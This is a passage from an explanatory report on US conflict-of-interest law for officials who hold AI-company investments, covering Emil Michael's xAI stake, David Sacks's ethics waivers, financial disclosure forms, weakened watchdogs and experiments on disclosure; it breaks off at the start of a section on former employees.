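Perplexity and four other companies had the right to buy back Michael's unvested stock for no more than he had paid. Some of his options in other start-ups would expire three months after he stopped working for them. A company that wanted to extend his options had to do so before he took office, to avoid giving a new benefit to a serving official. If a company extended them, Michael would have to stay out of contracts and other matters involving that company for two years.

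These obstacles can make a late sale unavoidable, but they can also give an excuse to an official who is delaying because they expect the price to rise. Others can more easily tell which is true if the official requests an extension in writing and keeps a record of attempts to sell.

### Emil Michael's xAI stake

In March 2025, Michael also reported owning a stake in Elon Musk's xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million, held through an entity called KQ Partners, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. He mentioned neither xAI nor KQ Partners in his ethics agreement, so the agreement did not expressly set a 90-day deadline for selling the stake. His general promises still covered it, because he had agreed to obey section 208 for every financial interest he knew about and to consult an ethics official if a conflict arose.

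Senators knew before Michael's confirmation that his investments might create conflicts of interest. Warren wrote to him about his relationships with technology companies that might seek defence contracts and asked him to recuse himself from some matters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Michael takes office |
| July 2025 | The Pentagon selects xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
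| August 2025 | The 90 days run out for the 33 holdings he had agreed to sell |
| 18 December 2025 | OGE issues a certificate of divestiture for his xAI stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Michael sells the xAI stake for between $5 million and $25 million |
| June 2026 | Michael sells his Perplexity shares |
| 31 August 2026 | The Pentagon announces that Grok has joined GenAI.mil |

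GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's AI platform, intended for about three million military and civilian staff. The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says officials entered into the xAI agreement on the day they announced it. They had probably been negotiating it when OGE issued Michael's certificate four days earlier. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the platform at the same time.

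Disclosure forms give values in broad ranges, so Michael's exact profit is unknown. The stake's reported value rose by between $4 million and $24.5 million. IBTimes UK put the gain at $24 million, which is close to the maximum and not necessarily the likely figure. Neither the buyer's identity nor the price Michael originally paid is public. Some of the increase may have come before he took office, if the March 2025 figure relied on an old funding round.

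Michael went on to lead the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an xAI competitor. He later joined the White House's Super Intelligence Force, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

### What a prosecutor would have to show

Several elements of section 208 would be fairly easy to establish. The July selection and the December agreement both involved a named company, so they were particular matters. Michael had reported the stake, so he knew about it. xAI stood to gain from supplying the Pentagon. The exemptions for small holdings would not have applied, since xAI's shares were not publicly traded.

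Michael's participation is harder to establish. A prosecutor would need evidence that he participated personally and substantially in at least one of the deals, for instance by approving it, recommending xAI or closely supervising the negotiators. IBTimes UK describes him as managing the department's dealings with AI companies, which makes his involvement plausible, but the article doesn't show that he worked on either deal. Emails, meeting records and signed approvals could show whether he did, as could a written recusal showing that someone else had handled xAI without him. If he did take part, a valid waiver issued beforehand and covering the work would be a defence.

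The certificate gives some support to both sides. It shows that by 18 December Michael and the ethics officials had recognised that he needed to sell, so he would find it hard to argue that he had overlooked the conflict when the Pentagon completed its agreement four days later. But applying for a certificate is the ordinary, lawful way to sell. The certificate gave him a tax benefit but no permission to work on xAI business before the sale.

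Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI, because of the "very high chance of violating the criminal statute". This is a strong argument that Michael should have sold earlier, but weaker evidence of a crime, because an official can work on many AI matters that have no direct and predictable effect on xAI. Still, the more of the department's AI work Michael handled, the harder it would have been to avoid matters that did.

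Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claims otherwise were false. The Pentagon did not answer detailed questions about the case. Parnell's statement could be accurate, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing whether, and from what date, Michael recused himself from the xAI deals.

Michael's ethics agreement allowed him to keep his Perplexity shares, so he missed no deadline in it by waiting until June 2026 to sell them. He would have breached section 208 only if he had worked on a matter affecting Perplexity during the year or so that he held the shares while in office.

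### Keeping the gains made in office

Even if Michael stayed out of every decision about xAI, he kept whatever his stake gained during his nearly eight months in office. An official who sells after taking office receives the price on the day of the sale, and no general rule requires them to give up the increase since their appointment. With a certificate of divestiture, they can also defer the tax on that increase.

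Recusal only partly addresses the conflict of interest from keeping shares in an AI company. It stops the official from using their own decisions to raise the share price, but the official still gains if colleagues sign a contract with the company that makes the shares more valuable. The official may also learn about the department's plans before the public does, which makes the timing of a sale look suspicious even if the plans didn't influence it.

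Selling early can be expensive. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said he had sold his stakes in xAI and the chip start-up Groq to avoid conflicts and had missed out on "massive gains", according to Haider (2026), in *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*. An official who waits might do far better, but the shares could also fall.

There is a reasonable case for giving officials time to sell private shares. A strict deadline could force them to accept a poor price from a buyer who knows they have to sell, and some good candidates would turn the job down. But needing more time doesn't mean officials should profit from the delay. Congress could give them months to complete a sale but make them give up any gain since their appointment. A smaller step would be to limit the tax deferral to gains made before they took office. For private shares, either rule would require someone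 to establish what they were worth when the official was appointed or took office.

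## Waivers that let officials keep AI investments

An official who keeps shares in an AI company can still act on a matter that affects those shares if the government grants a waiver. Section 208(b) allows two kinds, an individual waiver for anyone the statute covers and a waiver for members of federal advisory committees. Either kind must be granted before the official does the work, and a waiver signed afterwards does not excuse an offence.

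### The individual waiver

The official first discloses the financial interest and the matter to the person responsible for appointing them. That person can decide, in writing, that the interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect ..." of the official's services. Under OGE's regulation, 5 CFR 2640.301, the waiver should describe the interest, the matters it covers, the official's role in them and any limits on that role.

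Individual waivers suit small holdings that the standard exemptions don't cover. For example, an engineer at the US testing centre who owns $500 of stock in a private lab cannot use the exemption for small shareholdings, because it covers only listed stock. A waiver would let the engineer test the lab's models, and few people would object.

For harder cases, the regulation lists factors that the appointing official may consider:

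- the type of interest, such as stock or a job offer
- whose interest it is, for example the official's own or a spouse's
- how much money the official could gain or lose
- the value of the whole holding, and how it compares with the official's total assets
- the importance of the official's role, and how much discretion it involves
- the sensitivity of the matter, the need for this particular official, and any change of duties that would reduce doubts

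A small possible gain can favor a waiver even when the value of the holding weighs against it. Suppose an official has $200,000 in assets, half of it in one lab's stock, and a contract could raise the stock price by 5 percent. The possible gain is only $5,000, but the official's wealth depends heavily on the lab. The regulation does not rank the factors or set a maximum for any of them, so two conscientious ethics lawyers could disagree about whether to grant this official a waiver.

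### The waiver for advisory committees

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, federal agencies and the White House set up committees of outsiders to advise them. A member who is a special government employee can receive a waiver if the appointing official certifies that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest, so a waiver can cover a substantial financial interest.

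| | Individual waiver | Advisory committee waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | Anyone section 208 covers | Special government employees on federal advisory committees |
| Test | The interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity | The need for the member outweighs the potential conflict |
| Factors particular to it | The official's role and discretion, the sensitivity of the matter | How unusual the member's qualifications are, how hard it would be to find an equally qualified person without a conflict |

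Suppose a committee on model testing wants an engineer who owns $3 million of a lab's stock, which is most of the engineer's wealth. An individual waiver would be hard to justify, but a committee waiver might be reasonable if the few other people with the same expertise own similar stock. The looser test for committee waivers makes some sense for a body that only gives advice and whose members can challenge one another. But AI has so few experts that an agency could nearly always argue that it has no suitable alternative.

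A narrower OGE exemption also lets committee members work on matters of general applicability that affect their outside employer, if the employer is affected no differently from the rest of its class. This covers a lab researcher's salary but not the researcher's shares.

### OGE's role and public access

The appointing official must consult OGE "when practicable" before granting either kind of waiver, and must send OGE a copy of the waiver. The consultation can be informal. OGE can object but cannot block the waiver.

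Anyone can ask the agency for a copy of a waiver, and the agency can withhold only information that would be exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, such as some personal details. But this right is of limited use to people who don't know that a waiver exists. On 5 March 2025, the White House signed a waiver for David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. The next day, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked him whether he had received any.

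### Special government employees and the 130 days

Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status for people expected to work no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the status in 1962 to let the government use outside experts part-time. Special government employees can keep a private job. They can also accept private pay for their government work, which is a crime for regular employees. But an investor in one of these posts may need a section 208 waiver just as a full-time official would.

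OGE counts any day on which the employee is paid or does more than trivial work, according to a September 2025 letter to Sacks from Warren and seven other members of Congress (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). A one-hour policy call therefore counts as a full day, wherever the employee takes it. The days do not have to be consecutive.

Special government employee status depends on the agency's estimate, at the time of appointment, of how many days the person will work. Under OGE's long-standing guidance, someone who unexpectedly works more than 130 days generally keeps the status until the 365-day period ends, when the agency must make a new estimate. The limit therefore works mainly when agencies estimate honestly. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, notes that special government employees largely count their own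 days and that no mechanism exists to remove those who stay too long.

### David Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures and remained a partner there after joining the White House in January 2025. He had said he wanted to spend half his time in Washington and half in Silicon Valley. Because section 208 attributes a firm's interests to its general partners, he needed a waiver for Craft's investments as well as his own.

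White House counsel David Warrington signed Sacks's cryptocurrency waiver on 5 March 2025. According to The Lever, an investigative news site, it covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Such matters can include legislation and policymaking, as Campaign Legal Center (2026) explains in a complaint about another official's cryptocurrency holdings. Sacks could therefore help write rules for every cryptocurrency company. The Lever called the waiver a "blanket" one, which is fair for industry-wide policy. But its wording would not have let him work on one company's licence application or settle a lawsuit against it.

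By the time Warrington signed, Sacks and Craft had disposed of more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to Weiss (2025), in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood*. They had owned Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, and Sacks had owned stock in the exchange Coinbase and the brokerage Robinhood. He was still selling three other holdings at the time of the signing.

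The remaining investments were mostly stakes in private companies, which are hard to sell. The two largest were in BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, at about 2.5 percent of Sacks's assets, and Lightning Labs, which develops software for Bitcoin payments, at about 1.1 percent. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported that Craft also kept interests in the blockchain company Chia Network and the game developer Dapper Labs.

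Warrington put Sacks's private cryptocurrency investments at under 3.8 percent of his total investment assets, according to a May 2025 letter from Warren to OGE, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Warrington acknowledged that Sacks's work could affect the value of these investments but judged them too small a part of his wealth to threaten his integrity. Sacks also had money in a stock fund and a venture investing platform that owned digital assets or might buy them. Warren asked OGE for a percentage that included these holdings. Sacks's financial disclosure form was confidential, so outsiders could not check Warrington's figures.

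### The AI waiver

The White House posted a separate waiver for AI on 13 June 2025. According to Axios (2025), the waiver showed that Sacks was selling his stakes in companies that build foundational AI models and in "hyperscalers", which run the largest data centres. The companies included xAI and Meta. He also sold Amazon stock, but he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), an NPR story.

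It made sense for Sacks to start by selling stakes in the few companies that train frontier models or supply their computing power, because export controls, testing agreements and rules for frontier models affect those companies most directly. But a White House AI adviser also works on policies that affect start-ups, and he kept stakes in some of those.

In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. Sacks had helped shape the order. The investor Marc Andreessen had argued that different rules in 50 states were "a startup killer". If Andreessen was right, ending those differences would make AI start-ups more valuable, including those Craft had invested in. Even if a single national standard is better for the country, as the order's supporters argue, Sacks would have had a financial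 interest in the order, so he needed a waiver to work on it.

Other officials with AI-related stock have had to give up more. Jacob Helberg, a State Department nominee and former adviser to the head of the software company Palantir, promised to sell his Palantir stock within 90 days of confirmation, according to his ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics. Until then, he would stay out of matters affecting the company unless he obtained a waiver. A waiver could cover Helberg for the short period before he sold, whereas Sacks's waivers let him keep investments for as long as he held the job. However, Palantir's stock is publicly traded, so Helberg could sell it far more easily than Sacks could sell a stake in a start-up.

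### A small share of a large fortune

Fortune (2025) estimated Sacks's net worth at $2 billion. Net worth is not quite the same as the investment assets Warrington used, but it shows the rough scale. The table compares Sacks with an imaginary official who has $500,000.

| Share of assets | Official with $500,000 | Official with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 percent (Lightning Labs) | $5,500 | $22 million |
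| 2.5 percent (BitGo) | $12,500 | $50 million |
| 3.8 percent (upper limit for all the private cryptocurrency stakes) | $19,000 | $76 million |

Using percentages has some merit. If a new policy raised the value of the stakes by 10 percent, Sacks would gain up to $7.6 million, or 0.38 percent of his fortune. The other official would gain $1,900, also 0.38 percent, and might well feel it more. People with $2 billion generally don't need another $7.6 million, and a rule based only on dollar amounts would make it hard for any billionaire to serve.

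But the same reasoning permits larger conflicts for richer officials. Someone with $100 billion could keep a $3.8 billion stake in an industry while writing its rules. The reasoning also assumes that rich people lose interest in a gain once it is a small enough part of their wealth, which seems doubtful for venture capitalists, who spend their careers pursuing gains of this size. The public also has reason to care about the amount itself, because a policy that earns the official who wrote it $7.6 million looks bad whatever else that official owns.

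OGE's rules use more than percentages. The standard exemptions for small shareholdings have fixed dollar limits, none above $50,000, and the waiver factors include the possible gain and the official's role. Sacks's role counted heavily against him because he chaired the president's working group on digital assets and his advice could affect the whole industry. The better arguments for his cryptocurrency waiver were that he had already sold most of his exposure, that the rest was hard to sell, and that he could work only on industry-wide matters. The case would have been stronger if the White House had also set a deadline for selling the rest.

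### The dispute over the waivers

At the end of November 2025, New York Times reporters published an investigation concluding that Sacks had positioned himself to profit from his government role. They counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks and Craft, including 449 in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. They also identified 438 companies that were labelled as software or hardware businesses but promoted their AI, a group that overlaps with the companies tied to AI.

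The labels matter because a sound waiver depends on an accurate description of the investments. An ethics lawyer who sees "software" next to a company that sells an AI product may underestimate how much of the portfolio AI policy could affect. But the total of 449 is a limited measure of the conflict, because many companies that venture firms invest in fail, and a company can use AI without gaining much from any particular federal policy. Judging the conflict would require knowing how much Sacks's share of each company was worth and which policies could change that.

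Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. In a radio report by Allyn (2025), she said they gave Sacks "carte blanche" to influence AI policy in ways that could greatly affect his finances. She also compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. A valid waiver is like a pardon in that someone who acts within it commits no offence under section 208. But unlike a pardon, which needs no justification, a waiver requires a finding about the size of the interest and protects only the work it covers.

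Sacks said the Times had wilfully misrepresented the facts, and he hired a defamation law firm. On his podcast, he said that he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that the job had cost him a lot of money. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he took the job to get rich, but a weaker answer to concerns about the investments he kept, which could still influence his advice even if he had lost money overall.

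Sacks also said that OGE had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments, though he would not have needed a waiver for investments that created no conflict. "Approved" seems too strong for at least the cryptocurrency waiver, because Warrington wrote that he had consulted OGE but that the decision was ultimately the White House's. Trump had fired OGE's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier, and Warren asked whether the consultation took place before or after the firing.

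Several technology executives defended Sacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "grateful we have him", according to AFP's *David Sacks* (2025), and Marc Benioff of Salesforce praised his judgment. Their support is some evidence that Sacks understood the industry, but their companies had a stake in his policies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted AI labs to pause their pursuit of superintelligence and thought Sacks gave too little weight to public safety. He told NPR that Sacks's conflicts of interest bothered him less than Sacks's judgment.

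Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a bill, the SEER Act, that would require OGE's agreement before the White House could issue waivers like these. It would also have made Sacks's disclosure form public and forced him to stay out of more matters affecting his investments, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025). Requiring OGE's agreement would give the decision to someone outside the official's chain of command, but it is uncertain how much that would help if the president can fire OGE's director for refusing.

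### Counting Sacks's days

The September 2025 letter questioned whether Sacks had already worked more than the limit of 130 days. He would have reached the limit on 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or on 25 July if he had worked every business day. The letter was written on the 167th business day.

Craft said Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the 130-day limit, and the White House said it counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto czar. That could be true, but it leaves little room for error. A year has about 250 business days, so someone who worked half of them would use 125 days. Answering a few substantive White House emails from California on six other days would put them over the limit. The lawmakers asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked, including any work outside Washington.

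Sacks left the post in March 2026, about 14 months after he started. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he first indicated in a television interview that his term had ended under the 130-day limit, and that an administration official then confirmed he was no longer czar. It also reports that he did not serve the 130 days consecutively. They average about two days a week if they cover his whole time in the job, or two and a half if they cover only the last 365 days. Either schedule is light for someone who helped write the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the national AI policy framework of March 2026, and only a daily record could show whether he actually worked so few days.

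Sacks then became co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a White House advisory committee that he had previously chaired. Its members include Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*, Sacks placed his time as a special government employee in the administration's first year. He was still a "top Trump adviser on AI" in September 2026, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Jay Clayton received the title of AI czar in October, and Sacks did not hold it in December 2026.

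The rules that now apply to Sacks's investments depend on his legal status. If he serves on the council as a special government employee, section 208 covers him, his days of service count towards a 130-day limit, and he is eligible for the looser advisory committee waiver. If he advises the president informally, with no government appointment or duties, section 208 generally does not apply. He could then keep every investment, and recommend policies that raise their value, without a waiver.

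## Financial disclosure and who enforces the rules

Ethics officials can ask for a sale, a recusal or a waiver only if they know about an investment, and they learn about most investments from officials' own disclosure forms. The most senior officials file a public form, OGE Form 278e, and many others file a confidential one, OGE Form 450.

### The public form

The president, the vice president and nominees for most Senate-confirmed posts file Form 278e, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Types of Reports and Filing Deadlines*, a guide for agency reviewers. So do political appointees in policy-making jobs and officials outside the ordinary civil service pay scale who earn at least 120 percent of the minimum salary for its top grade. White House staff with a presidential commission also file it, unless they are special government employees like David Sacks, whose disclosure was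 confidential.

Someone who will work 60 days or fewer in a calendar year generally does not have to file a public report. For everyone else, the deadlines depend on the type of report.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Nominee | 5 days after nomination |
| New entrant | 30 days after starting the job |
| Annual | 15 May of the following year |
| Transaction (OGE Form 278-T) | 30 days after learning of the trade, and no more than 45 days after the trade itself |
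| Termination | 30 days after leaving |

The STOCK Act of 2012 introduced the transaction reports, which cover purchases, sales and exchanges of securities worth more than $1,000. Without them, the public might not learn about a January sale until May of the next year.

An agency can extend a filing deadline by up to 90 days. Anyone who files more than 30 days late owes a $200 late fee, which is unlikely to deter an official with a large stake in an AI company. The Justice Department can bring a civil or criminal case against an official who knowingly and wilfully lies on the form or leaves something out.

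Filers list their outside positions, income, investments, debts, gifts and arrangements with past or future employers. They also list their spouse's and dependent children's investments. They can omit an asset worth $1,000 or less if it brought in no more than $200. This leaves a small gap, because an official with $500 of stock in a private lab needs a waiver to work on the lab's contract but does not have to report the stock.

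### The value ranges

Filers report the value of each asset as a range. The lowest range is $1,001 to $15,000 and the next goes up to $50,000, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation. The upper ranges are much wider: $1 million to $5 million, $5 million to $25 million, $25 million to $50 million, and over $50 million (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). An official with $6 million of a stock would therefore report the same range as one with $24 million of it.

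The ranges also do not always match the limits in the exemptions for small shareholdings. If the form shows $15,001 to $50,000 of a listed company's stock, a reader cannot tell whether the official is over the $25,000 limit for work on regulations.

Filers can report the value of an asset that belongs only to a spouse as "Over $1,000,000", however far above that it is. This matters in AI because couples often work in the same industry. The form might show the same entry for a husband with $1.1 million of lab shares as for one with $80 million, even though section 208 treats a spouse's shares as the official's own.

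### The confidential form

Form 450 is for less senior employees with discretion in sensitive work such as contracting, awarding grants and regulating companies. Special government employees who are exempt from public filing usually file the form too. Filers do not report the value of their assets or the amount of their income, and the public cannot see the form, according to the Office of Government Ethics' archived page *Confidential Financial Disclosure*.

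An engineer who tests AI models for the government probably files Form 450, if they file anything. The form is confidential, so an outsider who doubts a test result cannot check whether the engineer owns stock in the developer. The agency's ethics officer can see that the engineer owns the stock, but the form does not give its value, so the officer has to ask for it before applying the $15,000 exemption.

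Confidentiality has a reasonable purpose, since many scientists would dislike letting neighbours and journalists see their household investments for the sake of a mid-level job. But the people who decide how to test a model can affect a company's fortunes more than many appointees whose disclosures are public.

### Three invented officials

Anna left a private AI lab last year and is now a senior Commerce Department official who files Form 278e. She kept lab shares worth about $3 million. Her form would show her old job title and dates, her exact salary since the start of last year, the shares (in the $1 million to $5 million range) and her arrangement to keep them. She would also have to list any stock options or restricted stock from the lab, because the Office of Government Ethics' *Appendix A* lists both as reportable assets.

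A reader of Anna's disclosure would see at once that she should stay away from the lab's business, but not how many shares she owns or how she valued them. She can value unlisted shares using any "recognized indication of value", and a value based on an old funding round might fall in a lower range than one based on a recent offer. When she sells, her transaction report will give the date and another range, but not the buyer or the price per share.

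Ben is a political appointee who left an AI safety nonprofit ten months ago, after three years there as a researcher. The nonprofit paid him from a Coefficient Giving grant. His disclosure form would name the nonprofit as a former employer and as a source of more than $5,000 in pay, but it would not normally name Coefficient Giving.

The form has a section for organisations that paid a filer's employer for the filer's work. A lawyer, for example, names clients whose fees went to the law firm. If Coefficient Giving had commissioned a particular study from Ben, it might count as a client. An ordinary grant for the nonprofit's own research does not fit that description well, and the form has no line for an employer's donors. If a grant were paid to Ben personally, he would have to report it as income.

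Ben's form could also omit several of his other ties. Filers do not report membership alone in an organisation, or positions in religious, social, fraternal or political groups. They can also leave out an unpaid seat on a nonprofit's advisory board if it carries no duties like those of a director or employee. Even Ben's job would eventually not need to be reported, because a new official lists only positions held in the current calendar year and the two before it. Someone who left a nonprofit in December 2023 and joined the government in February 2026 would not have to list that job.

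Carla works for a think tank, which is lending her to a federal agency for a year under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and still pays her salary. She files Form 278e, which is public, only if she fills an established post whose holder must file it. She does not file it if the agency has given her a set of duties created for her project, as often happens on such assignments. The agency may require her to file Form 450, from which its ethics officer would learn that the think tank pays her, but the public would not see that form. Neither form would ordinarily identify the philanthropy that funds the think tank.

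Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, so a determined reader could often work out who funded Ben's job. Carla's case is harder because the reader might not know she works for the government.

Listing every donor to every former employer would be unworkable for someone who came from a large university. But filers could reasonably name any donor that paid for their own post or supplied most of their employer's budget, which would add one line each for Ben and Carla.

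### How agencies check the forms

The filer's agency has 60 days to review a report. A reviewer looks for missing sections and compares the filer's interests and duties, often using a list of the agency's contractors and grant recipients. Reviewers don't have to audit anything, and under the regulation they take disclosures at "face value" unless something is obviously missing or ambiguous, or they know otherwise. If Anna left out her shares, the reviewer might notice that she reported no equity after years at a start-up, but might also miss it.

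Nominees for Senate-confirmed posts get the closest scrutiny. OGE and the agency both review a nominee's draft disclosure report and settle the ethics agreement, usually before the president formally makes the nomination. OGE also gives a second review to the later reports of Senate-confirmed officials and the most senior White House staff, but not to those of acting officials in Senate-confirmed posts. A department that relies on acting officials therefore avoids some outside review.

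Agencies must release a public financial disclosure report within 30 days of receiving it, even if they have not finished checking it. OGE posts the reports of the president, the vice president and the highest-ranking Senate-confirmed officials online. To see most other officials' reports, a person has to send a written request with their name, occupation and address, and the official can obtain a copy of that request.

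### Who acts on a violation

Suppose Anna helps negotiate a testing agreement with her old lab while she still owns shares in it. Her agency's ethics officer is likely to hear about it first. The officer can tell her to stop and refer the matter to others, and her managers can discipline her. But the officer works for the same department as Anna and may be reluctant to confront her boss.

OGE sets the rules that the officer applies, and it can order corrective action. If an agency does not comply, OGE can report it to the president and Congress, but OGE cannot prosecute anyone.

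The department's inspector general, an internal watchdog that can demand documents, can investigate what Anna did. The White House has no inspector general of its own, so a presidential adviser in Anna's position would not face this kind of inquiry. Only the Justice Department can bring charges, and the president can fire the attorney general. Congress can subpoena Anna's emails and question her in public, but it cannot convict her of a crime.

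### The watchdogs since 2025

Trump removed OGE's director, David Huitema, in February 2025. CBS News reported that Trump had fired at least 17 inspectors general without explanation two weeks earlier. Three acting directors followed: Veterans Affairs Secretary Doug Collins, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Eric Ueland. *White House Official Doubling as Ethics Czar Sparks Concern*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, said that every earlier acting director had come from within OGE. It raised the concern that a political appointee might give in to White House pressure to approve a nominee's disclosure.

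Ueland left in early December 2025, about when the 300-day legal limit for acting directors ran out. As of 18 May 2026, OGE had no leader, according to *Letter from Sen. Schiff and Colleagues to WH on OGE Director Vacancy* (Schiff, 2026). The seven senators who signed the letter asked who was making final decisions on White House officials' disclosures.

The office kept working after Ueland left, issuing Emil Michael's certificate of divestiture on 18 December. Career staff can evidently handle routine business, but they are in a weak position to tell a cabinet secretary to sell an investment.

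In June 2026 Trump chose Michael Chamberlain as director. *Trump picks conservative watchdog to head ethics office* (Bogardus, 2026) reported that Chamberlain had founded Protect the Public's Trust, a group that often raised ethics concerns about President Biden's appointees. That record shows an interest in enforcing ethics rules, but not yet a willingness to enforce them against his own side. His Senate hearing was scheduled for 19 November, according to *Nominations* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, 2026). The same hearing included several nominees for inspector general and Ueland, whom Trump had nominated to lead the Government Accountability Office, the agency that audits the government for Congress.

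The White House had nominated six inspectors general by then, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026). One was for the General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government. New inspectors general would fill gaps in oversight, but they would know that the president had fired their predecessors without giving a reason.

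### Few prosecutions

The two section 208 prosecutions that TRAC listed for fiscal year 2026 are too few to show a trend. Prosecutions in a broader category, official corruption, were 37.1 percent lower in 2025 than in the same period a year earlier, according to TRAC's *Official Corruption Prosecutions for June 2025* (2025). Most cases in that category do not involve shareholdings, so the fall is only indirect evidence about section 208.

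A low number could mean that ethics officers prevent most violations, or that nobody is looking for them. The figures don't show which, but the loss of so many inspectors general makes the second explanation more plausible than it was in 2024. The administration that takes office in January 2029 could still charge an official who broke the law in 2025, because the general time limit for federal crimes is five years.

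### The new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027. So far they have mostly had to rely on letters. Sacks had not answered Warren's March 2025 letter two months later, according to the Senate Banking Committee.

Some planned congressional inquiries concern officials responsible for AI. On 23 November 2026 Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, promised to investigate the chip maker Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce", which runs the AI testing centre. He was responding to Nvidia's reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, not to anything the centre had done. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists this among the inquiries that lawmakers have said they will pursue, and Hendrix and Jackson's tracker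 has a separate category for ties between the White House and industry.

House Democrats have also asked Trump's relatives and senior officials to preserve documents about alleged financial conflicts, according to the Associated Press' *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration* (2026). Sacks's waivers and Michael's xAI stake would be natural subjects for such an inquiry, because the most important missing evidence, Sacks's record of the days he worked and any written recusal by Michael, is in government files. AI will have to compete for attention with other likely subjects. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) mentions the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the Iran war and Trump's business interests.

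### Experiments on disclosure

Disclosure can help ethics officers, investigators and Congress do their jobs. Experiments give reasons to doubt that it also works without them, as people hope, either by making advisers who have to reveal a conflict behave better or by leading listeners to allow for the bias.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly, from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Other students, acting as advisers, got a better look and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and the rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told only some of the estimators about the second incentive.

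Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24, so disclosure roughly doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the increase, so disclosure left them worse off and raised their advisers' earnings.

The researchers suggested that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect listeners to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel freer to mislead someone who has had fair warning. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same team found a similar effect with estimates of house prices.

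Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

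In other experiments, disclosure helped under some conditions. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down.

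These later results fit the government better in one respect. Officials can sell their shares, and someone who knows that journalists will read the form may sell before filing it. An ethics officer can also require a recusal, which the students guessing the value of coins could not do. The public gets Anna's form from her agency, so nobody has to reject her advice in person.

The 2005 result applies most directly to officials who keep a conflict of interest and continue to give advice, such as a White House adviser with a waiver or a member of an advisory committee. Colleagues who know that the adviser owns AI stock may think they have allowed for it, and the adviser may feel that the waiver has resolved the conflict. The size of the effect could be quite different in government, because the participants in the coin experiment were students playing for small sums in a single session, whereas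 officials have reputations to protect and colleagues who can check their work.

Unlike the estimators, who could ignore bad advice, companies and citizens must obey a regulation even if the official who wrote it owned shares in a company it affects. Disclosure protects them only if someone with the power to remove the official from the matter reads the form and acts on it.

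## Former employees of AI companies and safety nonprofits

A researcher who leaves an AI lab and sells every share no longer has a financial interest in it. The impartiality rule, which deals with ties of work, family and friendship, covers former employers, but section 208 does not. An official who breaks the impartiality rule can lose their job, but doing so is not in itself a crime.

An official needs the ethics officer's permission to work on a matter if someone they have a covered relationship with is a party or represents one, and a reasonable person would doubt the official's impartiality.

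### Covered relationships

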